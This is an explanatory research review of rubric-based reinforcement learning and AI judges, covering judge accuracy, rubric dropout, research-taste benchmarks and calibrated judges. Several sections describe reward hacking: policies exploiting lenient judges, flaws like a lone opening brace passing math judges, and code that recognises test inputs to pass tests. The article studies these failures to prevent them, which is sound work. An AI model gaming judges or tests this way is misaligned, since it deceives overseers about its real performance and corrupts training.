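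According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), training against rubrics has become standard for tasks without verifiable answers. Some developers now have models write the rubrics too. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that the judge for Moonshot's Kimi K3 model writes a rubric and then ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself grades answers against rubrics, replacing a separate reward model that outputs a single score. This saves labour, but the policy and its judge are then likely to share blind spots, and the judge may favour its own writing style.

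### How a policy exploits a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They first compared possible judges with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the panel and the share of all criteria it wrongly marked as met.

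| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

All four judges were too lenient more often than too strict. Excess leniency does more harm in training, because the policy learns to repeat whatever earned the undeserved credit.

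Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the smaller policy did.

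The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. So a better judge can delay or prevent the decline, at least over a run of this length.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for points the answer only implied, and for claims that were merely on the right topic. Averaging several such judges would probably not remove these mistakes.

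A stronger judge also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original policy's. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Distribution shift affects the rubric as well as the judge, because an expert who writes a rubric before training can list only the faults they expect, and the policy may develop others.

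The panel is made up of models, so these results don't directly measure what people would think. On medical and scientific answers, its members agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. As training improved the policy, the two sets of probabilities moved closer together. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score couldn't serve as a warning because it kept rising until the end or nearly the end.

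*Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly removing some criteria at each training step, so the policy trains on a changing rubric. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training. Random removal can make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add missing criteria.

### Which flaws does training find?

Some AI judges accept absurd answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied when a policy learns to exploit this. Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems against reference answers. Six of the seven judges scored 93% to 99% accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally.

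A flaw can be reinforced only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits is

exposure = 256 × (share of answers with the flaw) × (chance that the judge accepts it)

Suppose 2% of answers contain a flaw that the judge accepts 70% of the time, and 0.5% contain another flaw that it accepts 90% of the time. The first flaw has an exposure of 3.6 and the second has an exposure of 1.2, so training is likely to exploit the first sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

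The researchers planted 14 such flaws in a small policy by adding examples to its fine-tuning data. In the main experiment, the policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one on only 13%.

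Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted answer gets a weight of 2.5 if the judge accepts only one of eight answers, and about 0.5 if it accepts six. An exploit therefore gets nearly five times as much reinforcement when it is the only accepted answer to a hard problem as when the judge also accepts five correct answers.

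Without planted examples, only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original policy had any of these flaws, and none of the control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps. This fits Shang and colleagues' earlier result that wrong scores on very rare answers matter little in a short run. But larger runs sample many more answers, and developers often fine-tune on text from other models, which can introduce these flaws.

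### Can AI judges recognise good research?

AI judges are least proven on work that even experts find hard to assess. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

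Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agreement rose to 68% on judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion. Ninety-two pairs remained after filtering for confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale and limiting how often any proposal could appear. Other researchers' scores matched the labels on an estimated 77% of these pairs.

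The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. Most of the others scored close to 50%, and the lowest about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is better. Two of the models near 50%, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents, so progress on other tasks had evidently not made models reliably better at this one.

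Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Both the experts and the models had been told not to give much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, but Baig and colleagues found that the models often focused on this anyway. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

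Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent too little time on each proposal, only about ten minutes, and that the model had too little information because it couldn't search the web.

The better result in *InsightPro* doesn't necessarily contradict this. Its ideas came from six different systems, which probably made the differences in quality easier to see, and it measured correlation instead of choices between pairs. *TASTE* also shows how much time good human labels take on such tasks. According to the paper's timetable, scoring and discussion took about 90 researcher-hours, nearly an hour for every pair in the final test.

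### Checks with no training data

A proof checker or test suite avoids the usual distribution shift because it isn't fitted to a sample of answers. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, even if the proof is unlike any earlier one. An answer key applies equally to the policy's first answer and its millionth. Developers can therefore train for much longer without the reward becoming less accurate, and they get a correct reward for each new problem without a person reading the answers. This is why reinforcement learning has scaled so well in mathematics and code.

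People still have to supply problems with known answers, or write the tests. Checks also miss some errors. An answer key accepts a correct result reached by faulty reasoning, and a proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

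An incomplete check does the most damage on problems the policy can't yet solve. Suppose one answer in a thousand passes the tests through a trick, such as recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The policy also writes a correct program 20% of the time on an easy problem, but only once in 100,000 attempts on a hard one.

| Problem | Correct answers before training | Tricks before training | Tricks as a share of passing answers |
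|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99% |

Correct programs and tricks both score 1, so under the standard objective training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The last column therefore stays the same, while passing answers grow to make up most of what the policy writes. On the hard problem, the same tests wrongly accept only 0.1% of the policy's answers at the start, but nearly all of them by the end of training.

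A model that learns a trick on one problem can also become more likely to use it on others. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which exploits in about 1% of fine-tuning examples were enough for the behaviour to return during reinforcement learning. When developers find a loophole, they can add hidden tests or fix the check. Unlike new human preferences, a corrected test applies exactly to every later answer.

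### Can a judge match an answer key?

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this in November 2026 by training the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards. They ask their judge, which never sees the answer key, whether an answer is correct. They put the options in both orders, average the two probabilities, and correct the average p with two numbers:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b)))

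They set a to 1.036 and b to −0.556 using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept both values fixed. This correction lowers a probability of 80% to about 71%. The conventional judge used the same underlying model, prompt and type of correction, but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy after 100 steps |
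|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Conventional judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a control, needed because some models improve during reinforcement learning even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Here it produced almost no gain, so the improvement with the judges and the answer key came from what they rewarded.

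The policy also did not learn to exploit the calibrated judge. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 steps, while the gap for the conventional judge was 0.09 to 0.13. The calibration data contained no answers from this policy, so the calibrated judge's accuracy carried over to answers from a new and changing model.

The conditions were favourable, though. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and the problems had answer keys, which let the researchers confirm that the judge stayed accurate. A developer couldn't check a judge's accuracy so easily on essays. There was also only one run for each reward.

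Another version of the judge also gave partial credit. Training with it for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key. The difference was within the margin of error, but it is consistent with the judge's overconfidence on hard problems, mentioned earlier. The judge was also overconfident about code. Programs it rated more than 90% likely to be correct were correct only 74% of the time, probably because it read the code without running it.

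A judge can still provide information that an answer key doesn't. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the untrained policy failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems. An answer key scores all of those attempts zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. The researchers gave failed attempts partial credit for the steps before the first error. The policy trained on the combined reward scored 75.7% on MATH500, slightly but not significantly better than with the answer key alone.

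### What do developers still need people for?

Human comparisons are still central to some products, such as Meta's character chatbots, because no test suite can measure which reply is more engaging. DeepSeek-R1's developers used another model to judge helpfulness, but avoided learned reward models for reasoning because of their cost and the risk of reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* used no new human labels, but its reward model came from a project in which people had helped check the training data.

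As AI judges take over routine scoring, people increasingly write the standards and check the judges. The calibrated judge still needed about a thousand labelled answers, though that is far fewer than a conventional reward model needs. Baig and colleagues used human judgement as the reference for safety proposals because they had no better measure of the truth. For tasks like these, developers need experts to assess whether a judge is good enough to replace expert judgement.

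### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers would need fewer judges if training on mathematics and code also made models better at work that nobody can check automatically. Some carry-over seems likely because planning, finding errors and testing ideas are useful in many fields. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) asked models to design AI experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched experts' results using less than half their computing time. The leading models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

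Sceptics argue that models improve most where results provide feedback. Sherburn's tasks were open-ended, but each experiment returned a result and each task had a score. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that researchers published the following year. The models anticipated broad directions fairly well but were much worse at specific approaches. Human reviewers also rated proposals with no counterpart in the published work as the least likely to succeed.

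In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar imbalance in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misreads what users want. He also thinks it is very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but we would expect it if training had improved how well the model scored on the reward more than its judgement about the task.

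None of these comparisons isolates the effect of verifiable rewards, because leading models also train on human preferences, AI feedback and examples. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without verifiable rewards, then have experts judge both on tasks that can't be checked automatically. For now, developers often avoid the question by choosing tasks that can be. When researchers at Anthropic automated some alignment research in 2026, they picked problems where they could test fixes against an objective benchmark, partly because human judges can miss an automated researcher's errors.
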